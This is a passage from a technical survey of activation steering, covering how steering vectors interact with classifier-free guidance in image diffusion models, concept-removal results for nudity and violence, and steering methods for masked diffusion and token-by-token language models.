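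Classifier accuracy can also rise while image quality falls. Under strong guidance, the classifier assigned 29.6% of images from Lee and Lee's noise model to the target species, compared with 26.0% for the clean-sample model. But the noise model's images were less like real images of those bird species, with an FID of 36.7 against 30.6, and they repeated a few poses and dark backgrounds.

A useful test for activation steering would be to save the sample states from steered and unsteered runs, estimate their noise levels at every step, and then compare the finished images with real examples of the target, using separate measures of realism and variety. Repeating the test with steering stopped at different points would show how much of the drift the remaining steps repair and how much of the intended change they remove.

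## How steering combines with classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance runs the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and amplifies the difference between the two predictions. The effect of a steering vector therefore depends on which pass receives it. At a guidance scale of 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, a vector added only to the pass with the prompt can push the sample 7.5 times as hard as it would without guidance. The same vector at the same strength can push about as hard as it would without guidance if it is added to both passes, or in the opposite direction if it is added only to the pass without the prompt.

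### Steering one pass or both

Write p for the prompted prediction and u for the unprompted one. The guided prediction u + w(p − u) is the same as wp + (1 − w)u. If steering shifts p by a and u by b, the guided prediction shifts by

w a + (1 − w) b.

This combined shift replaces g in the earlier one-step rule, and an ordinary sampler passes the fraction 1 − r of it to the next state. The table gives the size of the combined shift at w = 7.5, assuming the vector would shift both predictions by the same amount a.

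| Where the program adds the vector | Combined shift |
|---|---|
| Prompted pass only | 7.5a |
| Both passes | a |
| Unprompted pass only | −6.5a |
| Prompted pass, and subtracted in the unprompted pass | 14a |

The shift in the second row is fragile because it is a small difference between two large numbers. The two passes have different hidden states, so the layers after the steered one may respond differently to the same vector. If the unprompted prediction moves 90% as far as the prompted one, the combined shift is 7.5a − 5.85a = 1.65a. If it moves 110% as far, the shift is 0.35a, and at 120% it is −0.3a, which pushes the sample the wrong way.

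The rows also assume that the program adds the same amount to both passes. Gaintseva and colleagues' method subtracts in proportion to how much of the concept is in the hidden state. In an unprompted pass, the hidden state probably contains little of the Snoopy concept, at least early on, so the method would subtract little there even if the program applied it to both passes. The result would be closer to the first row than the second.

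### Steering against the prompt

Guidance also multiplies the prompt's effect when the prompt opposes the steering. In the two-valued example, −1 and +1 are equally likely without a prompt. If the prompt makes −1 nine times as likely as +1, then at the midpoint the unprompted prediction is 0 and the prompted one is −0.8. With a guidance scale of 7.5, the guided prediction is 7.5 × (−0.8) = −6.0.

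A push of 0.8 would cancel the prompt's pull without guidance, and it still does with guidance if the program steers only the prompted pass, because guidance multiplies the push by 7.5 along with the pull. Steering both passes requires a push of 6.0 in each. Steering only the prompted pass therefore suits edits that contradict the prompt, such as removing nudity when the prompt describes it.

The same choice is risky when the prompt doesn't affect the feature. The two predictions are then equal, so guidance has no effect without steering, but it still amplifies a push of 0.6 in the prompted pass to 4.5, outside the valid output range of −1 to +1. A strength chosen to override explicit prompts can therefore be far too high for neutral ones, which is a good reason to reduce it when the prompt has little to do with the concept, as SHIFT's gate does.

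### What the next step does with the push

Steering one pass differs from steering both for only a single step. The sampler keeps one sample state, so at the next step both passes take the altered state as input, regardless of which was steered.

How much of the change survives now depends on both predictions. Let P′ and U′ be how far the prompted and unprompted predictions move when the state moves by one unit. The guided slope is wP′ + (1 − w)U′, which replaces D′ in the bracket r + (1 − r)D′. In the example above, at σ = 2 and the midpoint, P′ is 0.09 and U′ is 0.25. The prompted prediction moves less because the prompt has already made one outcome much more likely. With r = 0.5 and no guidance, the bracket is 0.545, so a small change keeps 54.5% of its size through this step. With guidance at w = 7.5, the slope is −0.95 and the bracket is 0.025, so the same change keeps only 2.5%.

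The effect reverses when the prompt makes a feature less certain. Suppose −1 is nine times as likely as the other value without a prompt, and the prompt makes the odds even. The two slopes swap, and the bracket rises from 0.625 without guidance to 1.145 with it, so the change grows. Guidance can therefore undo or amplify a push in later steps, depending on whether the prompt makes the feature more or less certain. These figures assume a perfect network and small changes.

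### Which passes published methods steer

Published descriptions often leave out which pass they steer, although the choice can matter more than the strength setting.

Tinaz and colleagues recorded activations from the prompted and unprompted passes at a guidance scale of 7.5 and trained separate sparse autoencoders for the two passes. Their early layout edits use the autoencoder for the prompted pass, and they describe the unprompted pass as bypassing the edit, which implies that they steered only the prompted pass.

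Gaintseva and colleagues' algorithm for CASteer calls the model with the prompt and doesn't mention an unprompted pass. But both passes use the same weights, so the version merged into the weights of SDXL and SANA would have to steer both. The merged and unmerged versions are therefore equivalent under guidance only if the unmerged one also steers both passes.

Code can easily determine by accident which passes are steered, as in *Attribute Vector Steering in Stable Diffusion* (2025), a hands-on guide to CASteer. SDXL processes the two passes as one batch, so each cross-attention output has an unprompted half and a prompted half. The guide records vectors from the prompted half alone, but its simplified code adds them to both halves. At the guide's guidance scale of 5, this changes the guided prediction by 5a − 4b, where a and b are the changes in the prompted and unprompted predictions.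 If those changes are equal, the total is a. Steering the prompted half alone would give 5a.

In the guide's 20-step runs, steering only the second half of the steps left the image unchanged, even at higher strengths. Starting at the third step changed the style while keeping more of the original composition. Steering both the conditional and unconditional passes may have contributed to the lack of effect from late steering. The guide's method also restores each hidden state to its original length after steering, which limits the effect of higher strengths.

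*Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) changes the text encoder's output using directions from a sparse autoencoder. According to eval-learn's documentation, the program adds the direction to the prompt's embedding and subtracts it from the empty prompt's embedding at every step. This corresponds to the last row of the table. If both predictions respond equally, 7.5a from one pass and 6.5a from the other add up to 14a, so guidance itself pushes away from the concept.

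Konovalova and colleagues tested SHIFT on Stable Diffusion 3.5 but did not state the guidance scale or which pass they steered. SHIFT worked well, lowering the CLIP score for Snoopy from 29.2 to 18.8 while changing the scores for five other subjects by no more than 0.1. If the program computes SHIFT's classifier factor separately for each pass, nearly all the steering can go into the prompted pass. For example, if the classifier gives the concept a probability of 0.9 in the prompted pass and 0.1 in the unprompted pass, the factors are 9 and 0.11.

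Meral and colleagues applied their vectors only in the prompted pass and kept most of the benefit, but the same test also left out the late steps and the image stream. None of the experiments described here varies the guidance scale w and the steering strength together, though such a test would be simple. If a method steers only the prompted pass, doubling w should have roughly the same effect on the push as doubling the steering strength, at least within one step. If it steers both passes and they respond equally, changing w should leave the push unchanged.

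### Does the unsteered pass weaken steering?

Tinaz and colleagues hypothesize that their early layout edits needed high strengths because of leaks through the skip connections and the unprompted pass, but they didn't vary which pass they steered when measuring editing success.

The algebra is evidence against the part about the unprompted pass. Leaving that pass unsteered gives a combined shift of 7.5a, while steering it equally would reduce the shift to a. The unprompted prediction has a negative weight, so guidance pushes away from any old layout in it. The unprompted pass could still weaken an edit at later steps. Unlike a leak around the edit, this would happen because the pass reads the altered state and guidance subtracts its response, as in the example where the bracket fell to 0.025.

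The unprompted pass contains information about the layout. Tinaz and colleagues could use its first-step features to predict roughly where objects would appear, though less accurately than with features from the prompted pass. Its hidden states also differ in structure from those of the prompted pass early on. At the first step, autoencoders for the middle block explained 73% of the variance in the unprompted pass and 63% in the prompted pass. By the last step, they explained 57.6% and 57.3%. A vector that fits one pass at the start may therefore fit the other badly.

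Running the same layout edits at w = 1 would separate the two explanations, because the unprompted pass then has no effect. If the edits still needed such high strengths, the skip connections or the vectors would be the more likely cause. Images follow their prompts less closely at w = 1, so the baseline should be unsteered images generated at that same scale.

### Models with guidance built into one pass

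One-pass models such as FLUX.1 learn guidance through guidance distillation, in which a student model learns to directly produce a teacher's combination of prompted and unprompted predictions. FLUX.1-dev takes the guidance scale as an extra input, which Konovalova and colleagues set to 3.5. They describe the four-step FLUX.1-schnell as distilled to a fixed scale, and set its guidance input to zero.

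The two-pass formula doesn't apply to these models because they have no unprompted pass, and the guidance scale doesn't multiply a shift in the prediction. Raising the scale from 3.5 to 7 changes the hidden states to which the steering vector is added, which could make steering stronger or weaker. The effect can only be determined by testing, because the network has learned to exaggerate the prompt's effect and may do so before the steered layer, after it, or both.

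SHIFT's results suggest that the steering direction, at least, doesn't depend heavily on the guidance scale. Vectors from FLUX.1-schnell lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy from 27.4 to 13.8 on FLUX.1-dev at a guidance scale of 3.5. Without the gate, FLUX.1-dev's own vectors lowered the score to 16.4 and the transferred ones to 17.0. For seven harmful categories at once, transferred vectors reduced the share of inappropriate images from 38.4% to 15.4%, but they also lowered the CLIP score between ordinary images and their captions from 30.9 to 28.6. This evidence about the scale is only indirect, because the two models differ in their number of steps as well as their guidance.

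Steering strengths don't transfer directly from a two-pass model to a distilled one. With steering in the prompted pass, the two-pass model explicitly multiplies the steering effect by the guidance scale w, and the distilled model doesn't. The hidden states also differ in size between models, so multiplying or dividing the old strength by w won't give the right new value.

### Guidance that changes from step to step

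Early image models usually used the same guidance weight w at every denoising step. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality in Diffusion Models* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2024) found that guidance was harmful at high noise, largely unnecessary at low noise and useful in between. Using guidance only at middle noise levels improved the best FID on ImageNet at 512 × 512 from 1.81 to 1.40. It also saved computation, because the sampler can skip the unprompted pass at steps where w = 1.

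*Dynamic Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance via Online Feedback* (Papalampidi et al., 2025) describes a later method that chooses the guidance scale for each sample at each step. Small evaluation models score the partly denoised sample, and the method picks the scale that scores best. On Google's Imagen 3, people preferred the results to the default in up to 53.8% of comparisons, and in up to 55.5% for prompts that test particular abilities such as rendering text. These rates are close to an even split, so the average gain over a well-chosen constant scale is small.

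Any such guidance schedule also varies the steering when the program steers only the prompted pass. Suppose the guidance weight w is 7.5 in the middle 40% of steps and 1 elsewhere, and the vector shifts the prompted prediction by a at every step. The combined prediction then shifts by 7.5a in the middle steps and a elsewhere. If all steps count equally, the middle ones account for 3.0 of the total 3.6, or 83% of the shift, even though the user set a constant strength. To keep the shift constant, the program would have to multiply the strength by 7.5 outside the interval, which would push the hidden states much further from normal. Steering both passes largely avoids the problem if they respond equally.

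Anyone who changes the guidance schedule should therefore retune the steering. Even then, the best interval for guidance is not necessarily the best for steering. Guidance pushes towards everything in the prompt, and at high noise this can leave too little variety among the images, which worsens FID. A steering vector for layout has to act early because layout settles early, and the edit may be meant to reduce variety there. At low noise, guidance may do little because it depends on the prompt, while a vector added to the image features can still change texture.

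### Recomputing the push at every state

Guidance can also do the job of steering directly, by comparing two prompts that differ in the concept. Facchiano, Lenssen and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Fields*, do this with flow models. At each step they run the network on the same state with the user's prompt, a target concept such as "clothed" and an unwanted concept such as "nude". The three velocities are v_src, v_tar and v_away, and the sampler uses the velocity v that minimises

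‖v − v_src‖² + μ‖v − v_tar‖² − λ‖v − v_away‖².

The terms keep v near the user's request, pull it towards the target and push it away from the unwanted concept. As long as 1 + μ − λ is positive, the minimum is at

v = (v_src + μ v_tar − λ v_away)/(1 + μ − λ).

Facchiano and colleagues chose μ = λ = 0.3 for FLUX.1 and 0.4 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, after a search that generated over 80,000 images. With equal weights the formula reduces to

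v = v_src + μ(v_tar − v_away).

This has the same form as classifier-free guidance, though the paper doesn't discuss guidance. It presents the method as a generalisation of steering vectors, with activation steering as the special case in which the added difference is constant. The formulas match in that case, but a constant vector added to the hidden states passes through further layers, so its effect on the velocity varies with the state.

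A recomputed difference is useful because it can fade by itself. In the two-valued example, suppose the target prompt makes +1 nine times as likely as −1, the unwanted prompt does the reverse, and we add 0.3 times the difference between their predictions at every step. Starting from −0.3 as before, the five pushes are 0.48, 0.48, 0.47, 0.07 and 0.00, and the run ends at +1.00. With a constant push of 0.48, it ends at +1.48. The recomputed push fades because both prompts lead to the same prediction once the state fits only one outcome. However, this method can't change a feature after it has settled, even if a fixed vector in the image features still could. A real network's predictions may still differ late in the run, so in practice the push may not vanish completely.

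For nudity, Facchiano and colleagues averaged the text embeddings of 50 prompts for each concept. They tested the method on two sets of prompts designed to produce nudity, Ring-a-Bell (79 prompts) and P4D (151), with 64 random seeds. The table shows how often an automatic detector found nudity. ESD fine-tunes the model to remove the concept, and SAFREE filters the prompt's embedding. The last column compares steered and unsteered images for 1,000 ordinary captions.

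| Model and method | Ring-a-Bell | P4D | FID from unsteered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1, unsteered | 70.7% | 55.7% | – |
| FLUX.1, ESD | 41.9% | 31.0% | 47.6 |
| FLUX.1, Steering Fields | 37.3% | 24.4% | 34.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, unsteered | 47.3% | 44.3% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, SAFREE | 36.1% | 33.3% | 46.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, Steering Fields | 29.0% | 23.4% | 46.4 |

Steering Fields removed the most nudity in every comparison, but more than a third of FLUX.1's Ring-a-Bell images still triggered the detector. Scores for how well ordinary images match their captions stayed the same, but the images changed, because the method has no gate and pushes towards "clothed" even on unrelated prompts, such as one about a bus.

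For violence, a single pair of short descriptions worked better than averages over 50 prompts. The rate of violent images on one benchmark fell from 65% to 34%, compared with 37% for the best competing method. The FID on ordinary captions was 48.8, the worst of the methods compared.

Facchiano and colleagues also compared their method with fixed steering vectors made from the same 50 prompt pairs. They took the vectors from layer 16 or 17 of FLUX.1 and tried strengths from 2 to 7. The table shows the results for layer 16, which were better.

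| Method | Nudity on Ring-a-Bell | FID from unsteered images |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector, strength 2 | 65.0% | 35.7 |
| Fixed vector, strength 5 | 57.1% | 37.2 |
| Fixed vector, strength 6 | 48.3% | 38.8 |
| Fixed vector, strength 7 | 41.8% | 40.6 |
| Steering Fields | 37.3% | 34.2 |

Nudity was still falling by 6 to 9 points per unit of strength at the end of the tested range, so a fixed vector at strength 8 might well have matched Steering Fields on that measure, though probably with a higher FID. The FID is hard to interpret here because it was already 35.7 at a strength that barely reduced nudity.

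The comparison favours recomputing the steering direction, but other differences between the methods could also explain the result. Steering Fields acts on the network's output, whereas the fixed vectors came from one layer at a time. SHIFT, by contrast, uses separate vectors for 19 blocks and adjusts its strength to the prompt. A closer control would be to record the average velocity difference at each step and add these fixed differences to the network's output in new runs. Any remaining advantage for Steering Fields would then come from adapting to the individual sample.

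The same formula can edit an existing picture if the run starts from a noisy version of it. On 700 editing tasks, it scored 0.77 for matching the new description, against 0.70 for FlowEdit, a dedicated editing method, though the margins of error overlap. It kept less of the original picture, with a similarity score of 0.81 against 0.87, a tradeoff that also occurs with strong guidance.

Steering Fields needs more computation than a stored vector. The unsteered model takes one pass per step, while blending in a target takes two and replacing one concept with another takes three. Replacing a concept in a 28-step run of FLUX.1-dev would therefore take 84 passes instead of 28, while a stored vector adds almost no computation to the original 28 passes.

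On a model with ordinary guidance, the three prompts can share one unprompted pass, which makes four passes per step. If the sampler guides all three velocities at the same scale w, the unprompted parts cancel in v_tar − v_away, and the push becomes μw times the difference between the two prompted velocities. With μ = 0.4 and w = 7.5, the multiplier is 3.0 instead of 0.4. If the sampler guides only v_src, the multiplier stays at 0.4, so a value of μ tuned for one arrangement will be wrong for the other.

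## Language models that denoise text

At each step, an image sampler carries a fraction of the change made by steering into the next sample state. A masked diffusion language model works with whole tokens, so its sampler either keeps a prediction in full or discards it. Steering therefore builds up differently over a run, and it can also affect the text by changing the order in which the sampler fills in tokens.

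### How tokens become fixed

The text starts as the prompt followed by a row of masks, say 60 of them. On every pass, the network gives each masked position a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The most probable token is the prediction for that position, and its probability is the confidence. The sampler ranks the masked positions, usually by confidence, and writes the top one or few predictions into the text. It discards the rest, and the network predicts those positions again on the next pass. In *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation*, Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026) call the writing step commitment and divide it into choosing which positions to commit next and how many to commit per pass.

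In each pass, a steering vector can shift the predictions at every masked position, but the sampler fixes only some of those predictions as tokens and discards the rest. Steering therefore affects each token directly in only one pass. Adding a vector at strength 1 in every pass steers each token directly once at that strength, whether the sampler fixes one token at a time over 60 passes or two at a time over 30. The effect still builds up, because later predictions depend on tokens that earlier steering helped to choose.

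This gives early passes more influence. With one token per pass, 59 later predictions depend on the first token and none depend on the last. Many models also divide the text into blocks and finish one before starting the next. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, steering only the first steps of the first block had about as much effect as steering the first steps of every block. The best steps to steer still depend on the attribute and the model. *Steering Without Breaking* found that topic forms much earlier than sentiment on MDLM and that everything forms late on DREAM.

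A push can change the text by changing the order in which the sampler fixes words, even if the predicted words stay the same. Suppose the text so far is "The food was ___ and the service was ___", and the model predicts "good" with confidence 0.62 and "slow" with confidence 0.58. The sampler fixes "good", which has the higher confidence, and the next pass may then change "slow" to "friendly". If a vector for negative sentiment lowers the confidence in "good" to 0.55, the sampler fixes "slow" first, and the next pass may then replace "good" with "bland". When the sampler always takes the top-ranked prediction, a push too weak to change either a prediction or the ranking has no effect on the text.

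Tokens usually don't change once they are fixed, so later passes can't repair a bad one as an image sampler can repair a damaged state. They can only fill in other tokens that fit around it. Aigueperse and colleagues mention two samplers, ReMDM and CoRe, that can revise tokens already in the text. With such a sampler, later passes could also undo the effect of steering.

### Steering the order of commitment

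Aigueperse and colleagues steer by changing the ranking. At each pass they fill every mask with its provisional prediction and have a classifier score the resulting text for the target, such as negative sentiment. They then delete one provisional token at a time and score the text again. The drop in score is that token's contribution, which they rescale within each pass to run from 0 to 1. The sampler fixes the position with the highest value of

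λ × confidence + (1 − λ) × contribution.

With λ = 1 this is the usual ranking by confidence. The method changes which predictions are kept, but not what the network predicts for a given text.

They tested this on 300 openings of product reviews, with the model writing 60 tokens in 60 passes, and combined it with two ways of steering activations. DiffMean adds a difference-of-means vector. Activation Transport (ACT) shifts and rescales each hidden dimension so that its mean and spread move part of the way towards their values in negative reviews. The table shows the effect of lowering λ from 1 to 0.5. The second classifier was not used in generation, and its scores are lower because it also has a neutral label.

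| Model and activation method | Negative-sentiment score | Score from a second classifier | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, none | 0.35 → 0.63 | 0.26 → 0.40 | 9.5 → 10.6 |
| LLaDA, DiffMean | 0.50 → 0.80 | 0.36 → 0.57 | 8.9 → 11.5 |
| LLaDA, ACT | 0.51 → 0.75 | 0.41 → 0.55 | 9.2 → 11.2 |
| DREAM, none | 0.30 → 0.71 | 0.22 → 0.40 | 7.0 → 8.0 |
| DREAM, DiffMean | 0.44 → 0.80 | 0.37 → 0.59 | 6.4 → 7.8 |
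| DREAM, ACT | 0.42 → 0.76 | 0.34 → 0.47 | 6.9 → 8.4 |

Reordering alone beats either activation method alone on the first classifier, scoring 0.63 on LLaDA against 0.50 and 0.51. But reordering also uses that classifier to choose the order, which favours it in this comparison. The three score similarly on the second classifier, with 0.40 for reordering, 0.36 for DiffMean and 0.41 for ACT, and the activation methods have lower perplexity. Each activation method ran at only one strength, so the experiment can't show whether reordering is better than stronger steering.

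The evidence for combining the two methods is stronger. On LLaDA, DiffMean alone raises the first score by 0.15 and reordering alone raises it by 0.28, while the two together raise it by 0.45. The combination also has the highest score from both classifiers on both models. This makes sense if the vector makes negative words more likely and the new order locks them in while much of the text is still undecided.

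In a control on LLaDA without activation steering, random order reached only 0.41, with a perplexity of 13.1, so not just any departure from the usual ranking works. Ranking by contribution alone reached 0.70, but with a perplexity of 12.5, so confidence is worth keeping in the ranking.

Reordering takes 48.9% more time than ranking by confidence, mostly because the classifier has to process 1,890 versions of each 60-token text. One could instead use that time to generate extra texts and keep the one that scores best. On LLaDA, this gave a score of 0.48 and a perplexity of 10.9 in the same average time, slightly worse than the 0.53 and 10.5 from reordering with λ = 0.75. However, generating extra texts required random sampling, which may also have contributed to the difference.

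The method needs only a score for the whole text, so it also works for goals that have no single steering direction. One such goal is making a summary agree with its source, because what counts as agreement differs for every source. On summaries of chat conversations, reordering raised an automatic agreement score by 0.23 on LLaDA, to 0.54, and by 0.26 on DREAM, to 0.60. With a second, larger scoring model, the score on LLaDA rose less, from 0.84 to 0.91.

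### Changing how many tokens to fix

The second control keeps the ranking by confidence but varies the number of tokens fixed per pass between one and three. In its most target-driven setting, the sampler fixes more tokens when the provisional text already scores well, to preserve a good draft before later passes can change it.

The target-driven setting takes about 33 passes instead of 60, but its text is much less fluent. With ACT on LLaDA, it reached a sentiment score of 0.65 at a perplexity of 21.1, while reordering with λ = 0.75 reached 0.69 at a perplexity of 11.1.

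Fixing several tokens at once in itself reduces fluency, because the network chooses each one without seeing the others. Aigueperse and colleagues therefore compared the target-driven setting with a schedule that picks the number of tokens at random and takes the same number of passes on average. On LLaDA without activation steering, the target-driven setting scored 0.14 higher on sentiment than the random schedule, but its perplexity was 1.6 points worse. With ACT, it scored only 0.04 higher and its perplexity was 4.9 points worse. Across 15 combinations of model, target and activation method, the adaptive schedules were never worse on both measures, but this is a weak test, since in most comparisons they did better on one measure and worse on the other.

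### Recomputing the direction from a reference text

A fixed vector stays the same while the text goes from all masks to none. Avrahami and Nachmani (2026), in *ILRR*, instead compute a new direction at every pass from a reference text with the desired property, such as a positive review. They mask the reference to the same level as the text in progress and run the network on both. At the chosen layers, the hidden states h become

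h + α[A(h_ref) − A(h)],

where A averages each position with its neighbours. At α = 1 the text keeps its own variation from token to token but takes its local averages from the reference. The push shrinks as the two averages come together, so it is less likely than a fixed vector to carry the text too far.

For 50-token texts, this made 100% of LLaDA's outputs positive and 65.2% of MDLM's. The best competing methods reached 69.4% and 37.4%, but they choose among several candidate texts instead of editing hidden states, so the comparison doesn't show whether a recomputed direction works better than a fixed one. Early steering again worked better than late steering.

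The reference has to be coherent. In a separate test, shuffling all its words lowered the share of positive outputs from 97.3% to 61.3%, and deleting half of the words lowered it to 45.3%.

Steering strength can vary along the text as well as over the denoising steps. When Avrahami and Nachmani stretched a reference of about 60 tokens over 512 tokens of output from MDLM, equal strength at every position made 72.0% of texts positive but raised perplexity to 142.4. Strength that rose and fell in waves along the text made 50.0% positive, with a perplexity of 82.3. The waves also lower the average strength, so the lower perplexity may come partly from weaker steering.

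### TRACESTEER

The provisional predictions that a sampler discards still show where the text is heading. *TRACESTEER* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to make answers more accurate. After each pass, the method keeps the provisional answer with every mask filled in. During the next pass, it also runs this answer through the first 16 layers of the network. A small trained module compares the result with the current hidden states at layer 16 and produces a push for each position. A second module, the gate, multiplies the push by a number between 0 and 1, based on the step number and how uncertain the previous predictions were. The first pass is unsteered because there is no earlier answer.

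Both modules learn from correct answers while the language model stays frozen. The training loss rewards the correct token at each masked position and penalises pushes that are large compared with the hidden states. The modules add 269 million parameters to LLaDA, about 3% of its size.

The main test used 122 questions from TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Another language model judged whether free-form answers were true. In the multiple-choice version, the model answers a question correctly if it gives a true answer a higher probability than every false one. The fixed vector in the table comes from Contrastive Activation Addition, which uses the same direction and strength throughout.

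| Method | LLaDA, true answers | LLaDA, multiple choice | DREAM, true answers | DREAM, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 49.2% | 22.1% | 49.2% | 24.6% |
| Fixed vector | 50.0% | 23.8% | 54.1% | 25.4% |
| TRACESTEER | 57.4% | 43.4% | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| Without the previous answer | 50.0% | 41.0% | 51.7% | 27.0% |
| With constant strength | 45.9% | 41.0% | 47.6% | 28.7% |
| Without the size penalty | 11.5% | 36.9% | 37.6% | 32.0% |

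On free-form answers, the lead over the fixed vector is nine questions on LLaDA and five on DREAM, which is small for a test of this size. The multiple-choice lead is more convincing, at 24 questions on LLaDA and 14 on DREAM.

The comparison with the fixed vector changes several things at once. TRACESTEER has hundreds of millions of parameters trained on TruthfulQA's own answers, while the fixed vector is an average of differences. Training may explain much of the gain, since LLaDA keeps nearly all of its multiple-choice improvement without either the previous answer or the gate. A fairer control would train a single constant vector on the same questions and with the same loss.

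The version without the previous answer still computes a new push from the current hidden states at every pass, so it is not such a control. Its lower rate of true answers suggests that the provisional text helps, though the difference on LLaDA is again only nine questions.

When the steering strength was held constant, both models gave fewer true answers than they did without steering. This fits the idea that the strength should vary over a run, and in an example from Zhang and colleagues, the gate's strength generally declines from early steps to late ones. But the ablation tested only one constant strength, and a weaker one might have done better. On LLaDA, removing the size penalty did by far the most damage, leaving only 10.7% of answers informative. In these tests, the amount of steering seems to matter at least as much as its timing.

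TRACESTEER also raised LLaDA's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.9% to 95.1%. Without steering, a few worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 85.2%, so much of the gap probably comes from how the unsteered model responds to the question format rather than from missing knowledge. Modules that Zhang and colleagues trained only on TruthfulQA still improved accuracy on MMLU and four other benchmarks, which suggests that the modules learn more than the answers to one kind of question.

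### A progress signal in the hidden states

Image models receive the noise level as an input. LLaDA and DREAM receive no step number, but the share of masks in the text shows how far generation has gone. Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) tested in *Subliminal Clocks* whether the hidden states carry this information by training small networks to predict the fraction of filled positions from a single token's hidden state. The predictions explained more than half of the variance in that fraction at every layer of LLaDA, whether the token was a mask or a word.

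To isolate the signal, they divided progress into 100 levels and averaged the hidden states at each level, so that the content of individual texts mostly cancelled out. They could then move the signal from level t to level s by replacing one average, μ, with another:

h − μ_t + μ_s.

Near the end of the network, moving the signal to a later level made the model's predictions more confident, and moving it to an earlier level made them less confident. Random vectors of the same size had no consistent effect on confidence and changed the predictions about half as much. Nearly all of the effect came from two directions in the hidden states.

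Changes made at early layers mostly disappeared by the end of the forward pass, because later layers recompute the denoising progress from the text. This correction was weaker at early denoising steps, when a strong change could last through nearly all the layers.

The signal also affects which tokens get fixed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, setting DREAM's signal to "finished" throughout the run cut accuracy from 68.8% to 23.1%. The wrong answers often contained an end-of-text token near the start. A nearly finished text has many such tokens, so the change made them more likely, and the sampler fixed some of them early. The model has learned to follow one end-of-text token with more, so they filled the rest of the answer. LLaDA's accuracy fell only from 84.3% to 81.0%.

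### What this means for averaged vectors

Rulli and colleagues didn't test ordinary steering vectors, but their result shows how averaging over steps could go wrong. Treat each hidden state as a concept part plus a progress part. The difference of means between texts with and without the concept is then

concept difference + (average μ with the concept − average μ without it).

The second part cancels if both sets of hidden states come from the same mix of progress levels. Otherwise the vector also shifts the progress signal. For instance, if the positive texts are 60% filled on average and the negative ones 50%, a vector meant to change only sentiment also includes roughly the change from 50% to 60% filled. At a strength of 3, it adds three times that change, which could make the model overconfident or end the text early.

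Matching the runs by step number prevents this when the sampler fixes the same number of tokens in every pass. It can fail with an adaptive sampler, because one text may be half finished at step 20 while its partner is nearly complete. Matching the texts by the fraction filled is safer, as is subtracting the average activation at each progress level before computing the vector. This matters most for vectors at late layers, because few layers remain to correct the signal.

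Avrahami and Nachmani avoid the problem by masking the reference to the same level as the current text. TRACESTEER instead compares an unmasked provisional answer with text that is still partly masked. Steering by simply subtracting one set of hidden states from the other would push the model's hidden states towards those of finished text, but TRACESTEER's trained module can learn to ignore the difference in masking.

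Even without the progress part, the concept direction may change from step to step, as it can in image models. Using separate vectors for a few ranges of progress would show how much this matters. A program could switch between them during generation by tracking the fraction of filled positions, which takes almost no extra computation.

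## Comparison with language models that write one token at a time

Papers sometimes call steering in ordinary language models such as Llama or Qwen single-pass, although these models need about 200 passes to write a 200-token answer. The term is accurate for each position in the text, because the model computes the hidden states there only once and the program adds the steering vector once. A 50-step image takes fewer passes, but every pass recomputes the whole picture. If the picture has 4,096 tokens, the program adds the vector 204,800 times, compared with 200 times for the text.

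The text model can leave earlier positions alone because of how its attention works. Each attention layer turns the hidden state at every position into a key and a value. For a new token, the layer computes a query q, compares it with all the keys so far, and averages the values:

output = (sum of a_j v_j) / (sum of a_j), where a_j = exp(q·k_j/√d)

and d is the number of entries in a key. A token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so nothing the model writes later changes an earlier key or value. The model stores them in a key-value cache and reads them again for every new token.

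### How a change reaches later tokens

Steering a language model at one position can influence later positions through the key-value cache and through the token the model writes. For example, adding a vector at layer 20 changes that position's keys and values in layers 21 and above, and attention at every later position uses them.

Averaging limits how much can build up this way. If the program shifts the values at several positions by the same amount and the attention weights stay the same, the layer's output shifts by that amount times the share of attention on those positions. That share can't exceed 1, so steering 200 positions can't shift the output further than steering one position that gets all the attention.

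A change in the cache also can't return to the layer where it started. After steering at layer 20, the hidden state at that layer in the next position depends only on keys and values in layers 1 to 20, which the steering hasn't altered. The change moves up a layer each time it moves to another position, so it eventually runs out of layers. Only the written tokens go back to the first layer. In an image model, the sample state enters the first layer at every step, so a change can pass through the network as many times as there are steps.

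When a model writes one token at a time, as in masked diffusion, steering affects later steps through the written tokens only if it changes which token the model picks. Such a change may redirect the whole answer, because a model that has written "Sorry" continues very differently from one that has written "Sure".

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, model the carry-over with one equation. They measure how far each hidden state points towards the target behaviour, s, and assume that

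next s = φs + (1 − φ)β + g m + noise.

Here m is 1 if the program steers the current token and 0 if not, β is the level without steering, and φ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction that carries over to the next token. Steering every token raises s by g/(1 − φ) in the long run. With φ = 0.8, that is five times g, and about 90% of the rise comes within ten tokens. The equation resembles the propagation rule for images, but φ is always below 1, whereas the image model's multiplier can exceed 1 and amplify a change. Since s is read at the steered layer before the vector is added, g can only come from the written tokens. The equation is an assumption used to analyse the controller, and it fits gradual changes better than an opening "Sorry", whose effect doesn't fade.

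### Steering once, in the prompt or the cache

Because later tokens keep reading the cache, a program can steer only briefly and still affect them. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steer only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four. They tested four models on five tasks: refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness, and two formats for the final answer to a maths problem. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering every token, with less loss of accuracy on general questions or the maths itself. In some cases, steering every token had a stronger effect. The format tasks are the best evidence that the effect lasts, because the model writes out its reasoning before the final answer.

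As Zhu and Zhu acknowledge, these experiments can't show whether the cache or the written tokens carry the effect. They do work out how strong a single edit must be to replace many weaker ones. To match a strength λ at a whole set of positions, the strength at one of them should be

λ × (attention on the whole set) / (attention on that position).

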